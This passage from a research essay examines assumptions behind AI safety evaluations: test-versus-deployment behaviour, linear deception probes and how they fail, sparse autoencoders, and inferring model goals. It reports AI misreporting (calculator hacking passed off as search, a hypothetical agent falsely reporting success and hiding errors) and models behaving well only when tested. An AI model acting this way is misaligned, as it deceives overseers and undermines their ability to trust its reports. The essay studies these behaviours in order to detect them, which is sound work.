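One remedy is to make tests more realistic. The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) compares its test scenarios with real coding sessions from the institute's own staff, to find out whether the task or its surroundings reveal that a scenario is a test. Researchers can make the surroundings more realistic, for instance by adding the clutter of a real project. The task is harder to disguise, because some of the most serious risks arise only in high-stakes work that developers probably don't yet give to models. A model with enough information about how models are used could therefore identify such a task as a likely test, however realistic the details are.

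A developer can check how realistic a test is by comparing how often a model seems aware of being tested during the test and in ordinary use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) does this for a new language model. In most of the safety tests, the model mentioned being tested about as often as it did in ordinary use. The report adds that a lack of such remarks is not evidence that the model is unaware of being tested.

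Williams and colleagues avoid most of the problem by taking their tests from real use. They start with conversations between users and an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. A grader counts each kind of misbehaviour to give a forecast of how often it will occur after release, and the same grader counts again once the model is in use. The researchers did this with about 1.3 million conversations from four releases.

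For GPT-5.4, forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour were fixed before the results were examined. Across this and two earlier releases, most forecasts were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate. When a rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method usually predicted correctly whether it would rise or fall. In the 13 cases where it could be compared with a conventional set of difficult prompts, the method was right 12 times and the difficult prompts 7 times. But on the main measure of accuracy for GPT-5.4, the forecasts were no better than assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model.

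The largest error concerned calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser to do arithmetic and presents this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real one. The model's rate of awareness of being tested was nearly the same in the simulation as in GPT-5.2's real conversations, so a test can seem as natural to a model as real use and still produce an inaccurate forecast.

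Agents are harder to simulate because each step depends on files and services that may have changed since the original session. It would also be risky to let an unreleased agent act on live systems. Williams and colleagues therefore had another model imitate the tools, and gave it the original session, the code as it stood at the time and examples of past tool responses. A third model then tried to distinguish real sessions from simulated ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5 per cent of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. When the imitating model worked without these aids, the figure was 11.6 per cent.

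Records of real use allow the most direct comparison, but they are available only after people have started using the model. They also contain little evidence about rare harms. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a sample of 1 million has only about a 10 per cent chance of containing one. Testing for such failures still requires conventional tests, which are the kind models recognise most easily.

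### How far the assumption can be secured

The assumption that behaviour under test matches behaviour in use can meet, within limits, three of the five conditions that helped physicists secure the metric assumption. Researchers can compare behaviour in tests and in use without any theory of evaluation awareness, as long as their grader is equally accurate in both. The difference between a behaviour's rates in tests and in use is a violation parameter, which they can bound for common behaviours, but only after release. They can also state the domain in which they have checked the assumption. Williams and colleagues, for example, left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Even within that domain, many rates varied more while one model was in use than they changed from one model to the next, so a bound may not hold for long.

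The other two conditions are not met. There is no argument for extending the results from the behaviours and models that researchers have checked to those they haven't, and the forecasts, though good for most kinds of misbehaviour, were far off for calculator hacking.

Someone who thinks a model is well behaved and someone who suspects it only behaves well in tests disagree about whether its behaviour under test matches its behaviour in use, so a test that assumes the two match can't settle their dispute. Supporters of rival theories of gravity, by contrast, agreed on the assumptions behind their tests.

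## Whether concepts are directions in a network's activations

Someone who distrusts a model's behaviour can look at its activations instead. If a model reports success while its activations still record a failure, a probe might detect the lie even though the report looks honest. Most such probes assume that a concept such as truth corresponds to a direction in the activations, which is known as the *linear representation hypothesis*.

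### Four versions of the hypothesis

One can treat the activations in one layer of a network, often several thousand numbers, as a point h in a space with that many dimensions. A direction in this space is a fixed pattern of changes to the numbers. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) describes the hypothesis as a family of claims rather than a single one. Four claims matter for tests of AI systems:

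- *Readability.* A linear probe can tell from the activations whether a concept is present. It calculates w·h + b, a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant b, and answers yes if the total is above zero.
- *Steerability.* If researchers replace h with h + cv, where v is the concept's direction and c sets the strength, the output changes as the concept predicts and otherwise stays the same.
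- *Additivity.* The activations are a sum of such directions, h ≈ Σ aᵢvᵢ, and for any one input only a few of the amounts aᵢ differ from zero.
- *Universality.* Every concept that the network uses is a direction.

Researchers who can read a concept from a network's activations cannot always use it to steer the network, because a network may carry information that it never uses. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes the *formation* of a representation, which a probe can test, from its *use*, which researchers can test only by intervening on the network.

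Additivity is possible even when a network tracks more concepts than it has activations. Although a space with d dimensions has room for only d directions at right angles to each other, it can fit far more that are nearly at right angles. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) shows that the number of concepts can grow exponentially with the number of activations, even if a linear probe must be able to read each one.

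Different tests rely on different versions:

| Local test | Version it relies on |
|---|---|
| Use a probe to flag lies | Readability |
| Add or remove a direction to find out whether it affects a behaviour | Steerability |
| List the concepts that are active while a model answers | Additivity |
| Conclude that a model lacks a concept because no direction for it turned up | Universality |

According to Lee and colleagues, 612 papers had used the term "linear representation hypothesis" by December 2025, 447 of them from that year. Many justified a method by assuming the hypothesis was true, but few tested it statistically.

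### Park, Choe and Veitch's account

The idea grew out of research on word vectors, which are lists of numbers that represent words. In 2013 Tomas Mikolov and colleagues found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" is roughly equal to "man" minus "woman", which suggests that a direction represents gender. Such arithmetic worked better on some tests than others. With one set of word vectors, GloVe, it gave the right answer for 75 per cent of the analogies in one collection but fewer than 30 per cent in a larger one.

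Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, made the idea precise for language models. A model chooses its next word y after a text x with probability

P(y | x) ∝ exp(λ(x)·γ(y)),

where λ(x) is the list of activations in the final layer and γ(y) is a vector for the word. They define a concept by pairs of words that differ only in that respect, such as "king" and "queen". The concept has a direction g if the difference between the two vectors points the same way for every pair, so that γ(queen) − γ(king) = αg for some positive number α.

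Readability follows almost at once. Dividing the two probabilities and taking the logarithm gives

log [P(queen) / P(king)] = λ·γ(queen) − λ·γ(king) = αλ·g.

The direction g is thus a linear probe for whether the next word will be the female one. Adding cv to λ changes this logarithm by cαv·g, so "queen" becomes likelier relative to "king" if v·g is positive. Steerability also requires that adding v leave other concepts, such as capitalization, unchanged. So v must be at right angles to the direction that separates "King" from "king", and to the corresponding direction for every other concept that can vary separately from gender. Under some further assumptions, v is g multiplied by the inverse of the covariance matrix of the word vectors, which describes how their entries vary together across the vocabulary.

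Park and colleagues tested this on the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA-2, using 27 concepts such as gender, plurals and English versus French. For 26 of them, the differences between paired words lined up with a common direction much better than the differences between random words. The exception was the relation between a thing and its parts. In one example, the model continued "Long live the" with "king". As the researchers added more of the gender vector, "queen" became the most likely next word and "king" fell out of the top five.

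The theorems cover only the final layer, but most probes read intermediate layers, where experiments usually find the clearest linear structure. One of the tests was also less severe than it looked. The directions for unrelated concepts were nearly at right angles, as the theory predicts, but later work cited by Lee and colleagues found that random directions in such a large space are too.

### A lie detector under test

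In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research published several deception probes that other researchers have since tested. Von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, describe how one of them works:

1. Researchers take a set of true scientific statements.
2. They give the model each statement twice, once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest.
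3. They record the activations in one layer for each *token* (a word or piece of a word) of the statement, except the last five.
4. They fit the weights w and the constant b that best separate the honest recordings from the dishonest ones.

The two cases use the same statements and differ only in the instruction. The team trained another probe on role-play scenarios in which a character has a reason to deceive or to tell the truth.

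Such studies usually score a probe by the chance that it ranks a random honest answer above a random dishonest one, so guessing again scores 0.5. According to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026), a probe by the Apollo team scored 0.964 on a set of role-play deceptions with the 70-billion-parameter model Llama 3.3.

Von Klinski and colleagues tried the probes on the same model with harder material. They prompted three models to play 15 characters who reject established facts, such as a flat-earther and a Ptolemaic astronomer, and collected 8,916 answers. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted the model's answer in its ordinary role as an assistant.

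At first the honest answers followed an ordinary instruction and the false ones followed an instruction to play a character, so a probe could tell them apart by detecting the instruction. The researchers then placed both kinds of answer after the same character instruction. They also built three tests in which truth conflicts with something that often accompanies it. In the first, the false answer is the more likely continuation. In the second, the false answer agrees with what a character privately believes. In the third, the model is told to give 7 + 6 in square brackets, and the false answer, "[11]", obeys this instruction while the true answer, "(13)", does not.

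| Probe | Different instructions | Same instruction | Truth against likelihood | Truth against character's belief | Truth against obedience |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo, honesty instructions | 0.862 | 0.438 | 0.399 | 0.747 | 0.170 |
| Apollo, role-play | 0.941 | 0.819 | 0.720 | 0.640 | 0.393 |
| Von Klinski and colleagues' own | 0.980 | 0.976 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

A score of 0.170 means that the probe usually rated the obedient falsehood as more honest than the disobedient truth. It had apparently learned a direction closer to obedience than to truth, which was easy because the two went together in its training data. The researchers separated them in their own probe's training data by including questions the model had been told to answer wrongly.

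The failures show that researchers can find a direction and mislabel it. They don't show that truth has no direction, since all three probes are linear. The third probe's results support readability, but its perfect scores are weaker evidence than they seem because its training data directly addressed two of the three conflicts. Other confounders may remain. On another model, Gemma 4, a different probe scored almost perfectly on all three conflict tests but only 0.171 when both answers followed the same instruction.

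Researchers also disagree about what a deception probe should detect. *Position* (2026) tested the Apollo probes on sarcasm, on actors reciting a deceptive line and on characters such as a medieval peasant, and criticised them for often flagging these as deception. It treated the peasant's false statements as honest because they come from the character and not from an intent to deceive, whereas von Klinski's team counted a medieval physician's false statements as lies. A probe that always flags such falsehoods would fail the first study's test and pass the second's, whether or not deception is a direction in the network's activations.

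### Weekdays on a circle

Some concepts need more than one direction. Suppose a network stores the seven days of the week at equal distances around a circle of radius 1, which lies in a plane within its activations. A linear probe can still pick out each day. To find Monday, let w point from the centre of the circle to Monday's position. Then w·h is the cosine of the angle between Monday and the day in question:

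| Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.62 | −0.22 | −0.90 | −0.90 | −0.22 | 0.62 |

With b = −0.8, the total is above zero only for Monday. Six similar probes pick out the other days.

But no single direction puts all seven days in order. Along any direction, the values rise around half of the circle and fall around the other half, so at most five consecutive days can be in order. A single steering vector also can't move every day to the next. The vector that takes Monday to Tuesday would push Thursday outwards and slightly back towards Wednesday. Moving forward by a day is a rotation that takes two numbers to describe, the cosine and the sine of the angle. A linear probe can read each of these.

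The circle is therefore a counterexample to universality if every concept must be a single direction, but not if a concept can occupy a flat subspace with a few dimensions, such as a plane.

Real models do arrange weekdays this way. Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found circles for days and months in two models, GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and one for the years of the twentieth century in GPT-2. To rule out trivial cases, they required that a feature be *irreducible*. A feature is reducible if, after a suitable rotation and shift, it splits into parts that are statistically independent, as latitude and longitude might be, or into parts that are never active together. They proposed replacing the sum of directions with

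h = Σ Vᵢfᵢ,

where each fᵢ is a short list of numbers instead of one number, and the matrix Vᵢ places it in its own subspace.

They also asked Mistral 7B which day is two days from Monday while moving its activations to another day's position on the circle and replacing everything outside the circle's plane with its average. In the early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing all of the layer's activations with those from a question about the other day, so the model used the circle to identify the starting day. GPT-2 also had circles but got only 8 of the 49 weekday questions right, so having the circle was not enough to answer them.

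### What the circle is for

In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B answers month questions by ordinary addition rather than by turning around the circle like the hand of a clock. Asked which month is six months after August, the model adds 6 and 8 to get 14, then converts 14 to February. When the researchers copied the relevant activations from month questions into ordinary addition problems, the model gave the predicted sum, such as 14 (or sometimes 114), in over 60 per cent of cases, and it never answered with a month.

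The sum itself has a circular representation, but with periods such as 2, 5 and 10, which suit decimal numbers, rather than 7 or 12. On the circle with period 10, for example, 14 falls in the same place as 4. Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes to read these positions in addition problems, then used them to steer the answers to questions about months, weekdays and hours. This worked, though they had to make the change ten times its natural size. The result is consistent with the earlier interventions, because a model could read the starting month from a circle and still do the sum with numbers.

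People also disagree about the gaps between the days. Engels and colleagues found that "very late on Monday" lies slightly nearer to Tuesday than "very early on Monday" does, as if the circle represented continuous time. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) supports a similar view, reporting that distances between points along such curves match distances between the outputs those points produce.

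Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) argue in *Spokes, not a Ring* that the weekday circle is really seven separate states. When they moved the activations of Llama-3.1-8B steadily around the circle at layer 2 of 32, the output hardly changed near each day and changed quickly between days. When they did the same at layer 28, close to the output, the change was smooth, which explains the earlier result.

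They also looked for anything that might occupy the gaps:

- *Time of day.* Naming an hour moved a day by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, when neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart, and irrelevant phrases such as "very rainy" moved it about as far.
- *Uncertainty.* In sentences that hesitate between two days, the activations moved inwards towards the centre and not around the circle.
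- *Ordinary text.* In nearly 33,000 excerpts from the web, the context shifted all seven days together. After the researchers subtracted this shift, seven clusters remained.

The evidence on time of day is persuasive because it includes an intervention. Gupta and colleagues asked the model what hour a train leaves and moved the activations halfway to the next day. The predicted hour changed by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large step along a direction outside the weekday circle, which separates late from early, changed it by one to two hours. Time of day could thus be steered along a single direction, and the circle was irrelevant to it. It remains open whether the gaps in other circles contain real values, since some concepts, such as colour, vary continuously, unlike the seven weekdays.

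Other concepts seem to need curves. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (2026), which studies how models represent the mean and spread of a distribution, the best probe direction rotates as the mean changes, so a probe needs at least two dimensions. Additivity also did badly, since combining the curve for the mean with the curve for the spread did not reproduce the model's activations when both changed.

### When a counterexample counts

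Some counterexamples disappear when researchers choose a different concept. In a small network trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes could tell black pieces from white only 62 to 75 per cent of the time, which suggested that the network had no linear representation of the board. When researchers instead used linear probes to tell whether a piece belonged to the player whose turn it was, the probes were right 99 per cent of the time.

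The hypothesis that concepts are directions in a network's activations is hard to refute if it claims only that *some* concepts are, because a defender can always reply that a concept that failed the test isn't one of them. Lee and colleagues propose that researchers fix a model, a layer, a concept, a set of inputs and a tolerance ε in advance. The concept is then linearly readable if some linear probe's average error on those inputs is at most ε. This claim can be refuted, but it applies only to the chosen model, layer, concept and inputs.

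Few researchers still defend the claim that all features are single, well-separated directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) calls it "almost certainly false" for today's language models, but accepts that directions are a good approximation for some features. The looser claim, which allows flat subspaces, has held up better. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reported no known case of a pretrained large language model using a variable with a truly non-linear representation. Small networks trained to repeat symbols do use one, storing a symbol's position in concentric layers.

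### Why some restriction is necessary

A probe that can combine activations in any way could find almost anything, which is a problem for researchers who doubt linearity and might prefer to drop it. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) proved this for a more demanding kind of test, in which researchers check whether a network carries out a particular algorithm.

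One example is a sentence that introduces Juana and Kristi, then continues "Kristi gave it to". The algorithm has a variable that records whether the names come in the order ABAB or ABBA, which it uses to choose the last name. To test whether a network works this way, researchers look for a map that translates its activations into new coordinates, some of which stand for the variable. They run the network on two sentences, replace those coordinates in one run with their values from the other, translate the result back into activations and let the network finish. The score is the share of replacements after which the network gives the name the algorithm predicts.

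The theorem states that a map with a perfect score exists for any algorithm and any network that meet five conditions:

1. The possible inputs are countable, as finite texts are.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer.
3. In every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
4. The network's layers and neurons can be matched to the order of the algorithm's steps.
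5. The network solves the task.

The argument is roughly that a complicated enough map can identify any input from its activations, since no two inputs share the same ones, and assign whatever value the algorithm's variable should have. After the swap, the map can convert the result into activations that produce the right output, because the third condition guarantees that such activations exist. The map therefore performs the computation that the researchers attribute to the network.

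The experiments went further than the theorem, because they included networks that could not solve the task. One task was to decide if two pairs of inputs were both equal or both unequal. With the most complex maps, the researchers scored over 80 per cent on a small network with random, untrained weights. On the task with names, they scored close to 100 per cent on untrained language models with 31 to 410 million parameters.

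When Sutter and colleagues allowed only linear maps, the score on the 410-million-parameter model rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, and approached 100 per cent only at the end. The linear test could therefore distinguish a trained network from an untrained one. This supports using linear maps in that experiment, but it doesn't prove that the network's representations are linear. The linear maps also sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy. These maps allow a variable to occupy several dimensions, so a variable could still be represented as a circle.

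Another restriction that worked was testing the map on names that were not in its training data, where a complex map scored low. The theorem guarantees only that a perfect map exists, not that anyone can learn it from limited data or that it will work on new inputs. So researchers need some restriction to make the test severe, but it doesn't have to be linearity.

### Controls for a single concept

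A developer who wants to rely on a probe for truth needs to justify the assumption only for truth in the model being probed, and four controls can help.

*Shuffled labels.* The developer assigns "true" and "false" to the statements at random and trains the probe again. If a layer has 4,096 activations and there are 1,000 training statements, a linear probe can almost always separate the statements perfectly, however the developer labels them. Success on the training statements is therefore not evidence that the layer represents truth. On new statements, the real probe should do much better than the shuffled one, which should do no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Guo's team that used this kind of control and found that embeddings, which are lists of numbers much like activations, fitted attributes such as gender and age better than they fitted randomly reassigned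 ones.

The developer trains the same probe on an untrained network with random weights. If the probe does equally well there, it is probably picking up a pattern in the words rather than something the model has learned.

*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* shows why testing a probe on one new dataset isn't enough to establish that it transfers. Three of its five deception probes scored 1.000 on data like their training data. Four of the five scored above 0.95 on one new dataset, but the best score on another was only 0.706. In the training data and the easier new dataset, honest and deceptive examples contained the same answers and differed only in the instructions before them. In the harder dataset, the answers themselves were deceptive.

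In an intervention, the developer adds the direction to the activations and checks that the output changes as predicted and that a random direction of the same length has little effect. Gupta's team ran this test on a direction for time of day, and the random direction changed the predicted hour by less than 0.03.

Testing whether a probe has learned obedience instead of truth requires data in which the two conflict, a form of discriminant validation. Controls that use shuffled labels or untrained networks can't distinguish them, because shuffling breaks the labels' link with both at once and an untrained network has learned neither.

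A developer can also compare a linear probe with a non-linear one, using the difference between their scores on new data as the violation parameter for readability. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compared the two kinds of probe for truthfulness in three families of models on four datasets and found nearly identical results in every layer. Sutter's theorem is a reason to limit the non-linear probe's power, since a powerful enough probe might compute the answer itself.

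### Sparse autoencoders

The controls above suit a concept that researchers already have in mind. To find concepts they haven't thought of, they often use a *sparse autoencoder*, a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations from a few directions at a time. It calculates the amounts a from the activations h and then chooses a dictionary of directions D to make

‖h − Da‖² + λ × (number of amounts in a that are not zero)

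as small as possible. The first term penalises errors in rebuilding the activations and the second penalises using many directions. (In practice researchers replace the count with a smoother penalty.) The method assumes additivity. Its best-known success is a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Anthropic's model Claude 3 Sonnet. When researchers increased its amount, the model's answers turned towards the bridge.

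A sparse autoencoder could rebuild every point on a circle from two directions, but the sparsity penalty discourages using both at once, so it tends to learn many similar directions that each cover part of the circle. Engels and colleagues found the circle of weekdays by grouping similar directions and examining each group. Someone who looked at the directions one by one would see separate days and miss their circular arrangement.

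Researchers usually judge sparse autoencoders by how well they rebuild a network's activations and how easily a language model can describe what each direction responds to. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied these measures to networks with random weights and, in many settings, found scores similar to those for trained networks. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the directions reflect anything the network learned.

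*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomises the autoencoder instead of the network. It compares fully trained autoencoders with three versions that have some parts frozen at random values. The measures are how well each autoencoder reconstructs the network's activations, how interpretable its directions are, how well a few of them predict a property, and how well editing them changes the output. If these measures detect real concepts, the fully trained autoencoders should score much higher. The researchers were already suspicious because they had noticed that training soon stopped improving the fit while the directions stayed near their random starting points.

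Neither study rules out that some directions are real. Evidence from an intervention supports the Golden Gate Bridge direction, and a good average score doesn't provide that kind of evidence. But a list of concepts from a sparse autoencoder is not evidence that the list is complete or that the network divides its activations the same way.

### The five conditions

Here is how three of the versions compare with the metric assumption. The judgements are an interpretation of the evidence above.

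| Condition | Readability | Steerability | Additivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests do not presuppose it | Yes, if the labels are sound | Yes | Partly |
| Violation parameter with a measurable bound | Yes | Yes | Partly |
| Argument from tests to the general claim | Only for the final layer | Only for the final layer | No |
| Supporters of rival theories agree on it | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Stated domain | Yes, for one concept, model, layer and dataset | Yes, with the same limits | Partly |

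Universality meets the first condition because researchers could look for circles without assuming that every concept is a single direction. Universality failed that test, so the other conditions hardly matter.

For steerability, the violation parameter is the gap between the predicted and actual change in the output, along with any change in what should have stayed the same. For additivity, it is the reconstruction error, but an untrained network can score as well on this as a trained one, and a sparse autoencoder will represent any activations as a sum of directions because its reconstructions can take no other form.

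The most serious gap is the lack of a general argument. Park's theorems start from word vectors and cover only the final layer. There is no similar argument for expecting a probe that works for one concept in a middle layer to work for another concept or in another model.

Researchers disagree about whether a network represents weekdays as a continuous ring or as seven separate states, but both sides accept that a linear probe can identify Monday, so they agree on more than the debate suggests. Similarly, people who disagree about whether role-play is lying could still agree on a probe that separates true statements from false ones. They would disagree about what a deception probe should flag, and more evidence about directions wouldn't settle that.

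## Whether behaviour reveals a system's goals

A probe that reliably detected false statements would not explain why a model makes them. The hypothetical agent that reports success after a failed task might just have a habit of writing cheerful reports. In that case, it would probably be honest if the user asked for a list of errors. If it is instead pursuing a goal that telling the truth would hinder, it might leave errors off the list.

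People who say that a system has a goal may mean any of three things:

- *Consistency.* A utility function can describe the system's choices. Such a function gives every outcome a number, and the system chooses the outcome with the higher number.
- *Prediction.* The same function predicts what the system will do in settings unlike those that investigators used to work it out.
- *Representation.* Something inside the system represents the goal and drives the behaviour.

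A system can behave as if it had a goal without representing that goal. A chess program that looks up every move in a complete table of best moves plays consistently, and we can predict its moves by supposing that it wants to win, but nothing in the table has to represent winning. A model that had memorised consistent answers to a questionnaire would also pass a test of consistency, though its answers might predict nothing else it does.

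### One behaviour, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, showed that behaviour alone does not fix a goal. They were asking how a machine could work out what people want, but the argument applies to any system. A system's *policy* π specifies what it does in every situation. A *reward function* R scores each action in each situation, and a *planner* p turns a reward function into a policy, with whatever skill or bias the system has. An observer who knows the policy looks for a pair (p, R) such that

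p(R) = π.

Any reward function can be paired with a planner that ignores it and produces π, so without some assumption about the planner, the observer can't rule out any goal.

One alternative is especially awkward. Let −p be the planner that does with any reward function what p would do with its negative. Then

(−p)(−R) = p(R) = π.

A perfect maximiser of R and a perfect minimiser of −R therefore act identically. If R is money, the maximiser wants to be rich and succeeds, while the minimiser wants to be poor and fails as badly as possible. Watching them in more situations doesn't help tell them apart, because they do the same thing in all of them.

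It is tempting to dismiss the minimiser as a needlessly complicated story. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this reply by measuring complexity as the length of the shortest computer program that produces a pair. Reversing both signs adds almost nothing to the program, so simplicity doesn't choose between the maximiser and the minimiser. The simplest pairs of all are absurd:

- The system wants nothing, and its planner produces π whatever the reward.
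- The system gets a reward of 1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the highest reward.
- The system gets −1 for doing exactly what it does and 0 for anything else, and its planner takes the action with the lowest reward.

Any pair that explains the behaviour has to contain enough information to reproduce π, and the absurd pairs contain hardly anything more. A sensible account of a person would also have to specify which actions were mistakes and how bad they were. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this extra information makes the sensible account more complex than the absurd pairs, but they do not prove it, and the comparison depends partly on the programming language used to measure complexity.

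Even if all these pairs fit the same policy, the difference between them matters because observers see a system in only some situations, and systems change. An observer who knew what a system would do in every situation could predict it without assigning it a goal. Suppose a chess program loses every game. It may be trying to win with little skill or trying to lose with a lot of skill. If the developer makes it more skilful, it will start winning in the first case but keep losing in the second.

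### Assumptions that restore the inference

People often agree about what someone else wants. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about what goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour, and that these beliefs did not come from observation alone.

Researchers commonly assume *noisy rationality*, which means that a system usually picks the better option but sometimes errs at random. In one version, it takes an action a with probability

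P(a) ∝ exp(βR(a)),

where β describes how strongly the reward influences the choice. Suppose a system chooses A over B 73 per cent of the time. If β is 1, A is worth about 1 more than B, because the logarithm of 0.73/0.27 is about 1. If β is −1, B is worth 1 more than A. Nothing in the choices favours a positive β, so the researcher has to assume it.

Assuming noisy rationality leads to wrong conclusions when people's errors are systematic. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods such as wine. An observer who assumed only random errors would conclude that the digits are correlated with a taste for wine. Researchers can build a particular bias into the planner only if they already know about it.

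Experiments on behaviour can in principle identify a system's goal under stronger assumptions. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) lists these assumptions, drawing on earlier work. The system must see everything relevant, maximise its utility perfectly and generalise perfectly to new environments, and the observer must be able to design those environments. Arghal and colleagues think these conditions are unlikely to hold for agents built on language models.

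Another possibility is to look inside the system. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been playing very confidently. Alice calls. She may want to win his money, or she may want to flatter him by losing. Either goal would explain the call, but the procedure in her head would differ. If she wants money, she would estimate her chance of winning from the cards and call when it is above one half. If she wants Bob to win, she would estimate her chance from his behaviour and call when it is below one half.

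No one could tell which procedure Alice uses without knowing what its parts stand for. Researchers have the same difficulty when they label directions in a model's activations.

### Testing choices for consistency

Economists have tested consistency since the 1930s by looking for contradictions in what people buy. Suppose an agent buys two goods on two occasions, with different prices:

| Prices of the two goods | Amounts bought | Cost | Cost of the other bundle |
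|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 4 and 2 | 10 | 8 |
| 1 and 2 | 2 and 4 | 10 | 8 |

On the first occasion the agent could have bought the bundle (2, 4) for 8 but spent 10 on (4, 2), which suggests that it prefers (4, 2). On the second occasion it bought (2, 4) when it could have bought (4, 2) for less. If more of either good is always better, no utility function fits both choices.

The general rule is the *generalised axiom of revealed preference*. If an agent's choices show, directly or through a chain of other choices, that it likes A at least as much as B, it must never choose B when A costs less. A finite set of purchases obeys this rule if and only if some well-behaved utility function accounts for all of them. This result is Afriat's theorem, which *The Empirical Content of Revealed Preference in High Dimensions* (2026) states formally.

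*Does Anxiety Improve Economic Decision-Making?* (2026) defines the Afriat efficiency index, the usual measure of how badly choices break the rule. A bundle counts as rejected only if it cost no more than a fraction e of what the agent spent, and the index is the largest e at which the contradictions disappear. In the example, each rejected bundle cost 8 when the agent spent 10. If e is 0.8, the reduced budget is also 8, so neither bundle is strictly cheaper, the contradiction disappears, and the index is 0.8. A trader could exploit the inconsistency by buying each rejected bundle for 8 and selling it to the agent for 10 on the other occasion, for a profit of 4 on sales of 20.

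The shortfall, 1 − e, is thus a candidate violation parameter for consistency, but *Revealed Rationality* (2026) points out that the index e can equal 1 even when the choices break the rule. Suppose the agent buys (6, 4) when both prices are 1 and (4, 6) would have cost the same. Then, at prices 1 and 2, it buys (4, 6) for 16 when (6, 4) would have cost 14. These choices conflict, but the conflict disappears once e is even slightly below 1. Measures based on how much money a trader could extract from the agent are positive exactly when the rule fails.

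Passing the test can also be weak evidence. In the first example, an agent that spent its whole budget but picked its bundles at random would contradict itself only about one time in nine. The claim that an agent's choices follow a utility function would therefore pass with a severity of only about 11 per cent against the alternative of random choice. A severe test needs many choices with overlapping budgets.

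Even after a severe test, Afriat's theorem leaves three things open. The utility function isn't unique, because any solution to a certain set of inequalities yields one that fits the data, as *Inverse Reinforcement Learning using Revealed Preferences and Passive Stochastic Optimization* (2025) explains. The theorem covers only the choices in the data, so the next choice may not fit. It also assumes that the agent maximises the function, though an agent that minimises the function's negative would fit the data equally well.

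To test a language model this way, researchers can give it a budget and prices and ask it how much of each option to buy. *Revealed Rationality* recommends keeping the model in one role throughout a batch of questions, because a model can play many characters who want different things. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) reports that results vary with the wording of the prompt, the model, its version and the subject of the choices.

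### The dispute over model utilities

The best-known evidence that language models have consistent preferences comes from choices between outcomes rather than purchases. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) wrote 500 short descriptions of possible states of the world, such as receiving a pet parrot or AI systems gaining the right to own property. They had 23 models choose between pairs of outcomes by answering only "A" or "B". They presented each pair in both orders because some models tend to pick whichever option comes first.

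The researchers then fitted a utility function that allows for chance. Each outcome x has an average utility μₓ and a variance σₓ², and the model chooses x over y with probability

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²)),

where Φ converts the gap into a probability using the normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and both variances are 1, the model chooses the better outcome 76 per cent of the time.

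This function fitted the choices of more capable models better. Mazeika and colleagues also looked for cycles, in which a model chooses x over y, y over z and z over x. Random answers would produce cycles in a quarter of triples, but the largest models produced them in below 1 per cent. Some rankings were disturbing, such as their estimate that OpenAI's GPT-4o would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

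Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the form of the question had produced this last result. They asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on two scales. The four-point scale had no middle option, so GPT-4o had to favour one country in each pair, and its answers again produced a ranking. The five-point scale added a "no preference" option, which GPT-4o chose for every pair.

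In other experiments, Khan and colleagues asked five models survey questions and changed only the order of the answer options, or whether the model replied with a number or in words. These changes often shifted the models' answers by more than the typical difference between the answers of people in different countries.

The two results for GPT-4o are compatible. A system that is nearly indifferent may still favour the same option whenever it has to choose, as some people always take the left-hand path when both lead home. But Khan and colleagues averaged ratings and did not estimate how many lives in one country the model would trade for one in another, so they did not directly test the ratio of ten to one. Training could also have encouraged the neutral answers as a polite response. Mazeika and colleagues had already noted that the model might deny favouring any country if asked outright.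 The comparison does show that the ranking depends on the format, so any claim of consistency should specify the format.

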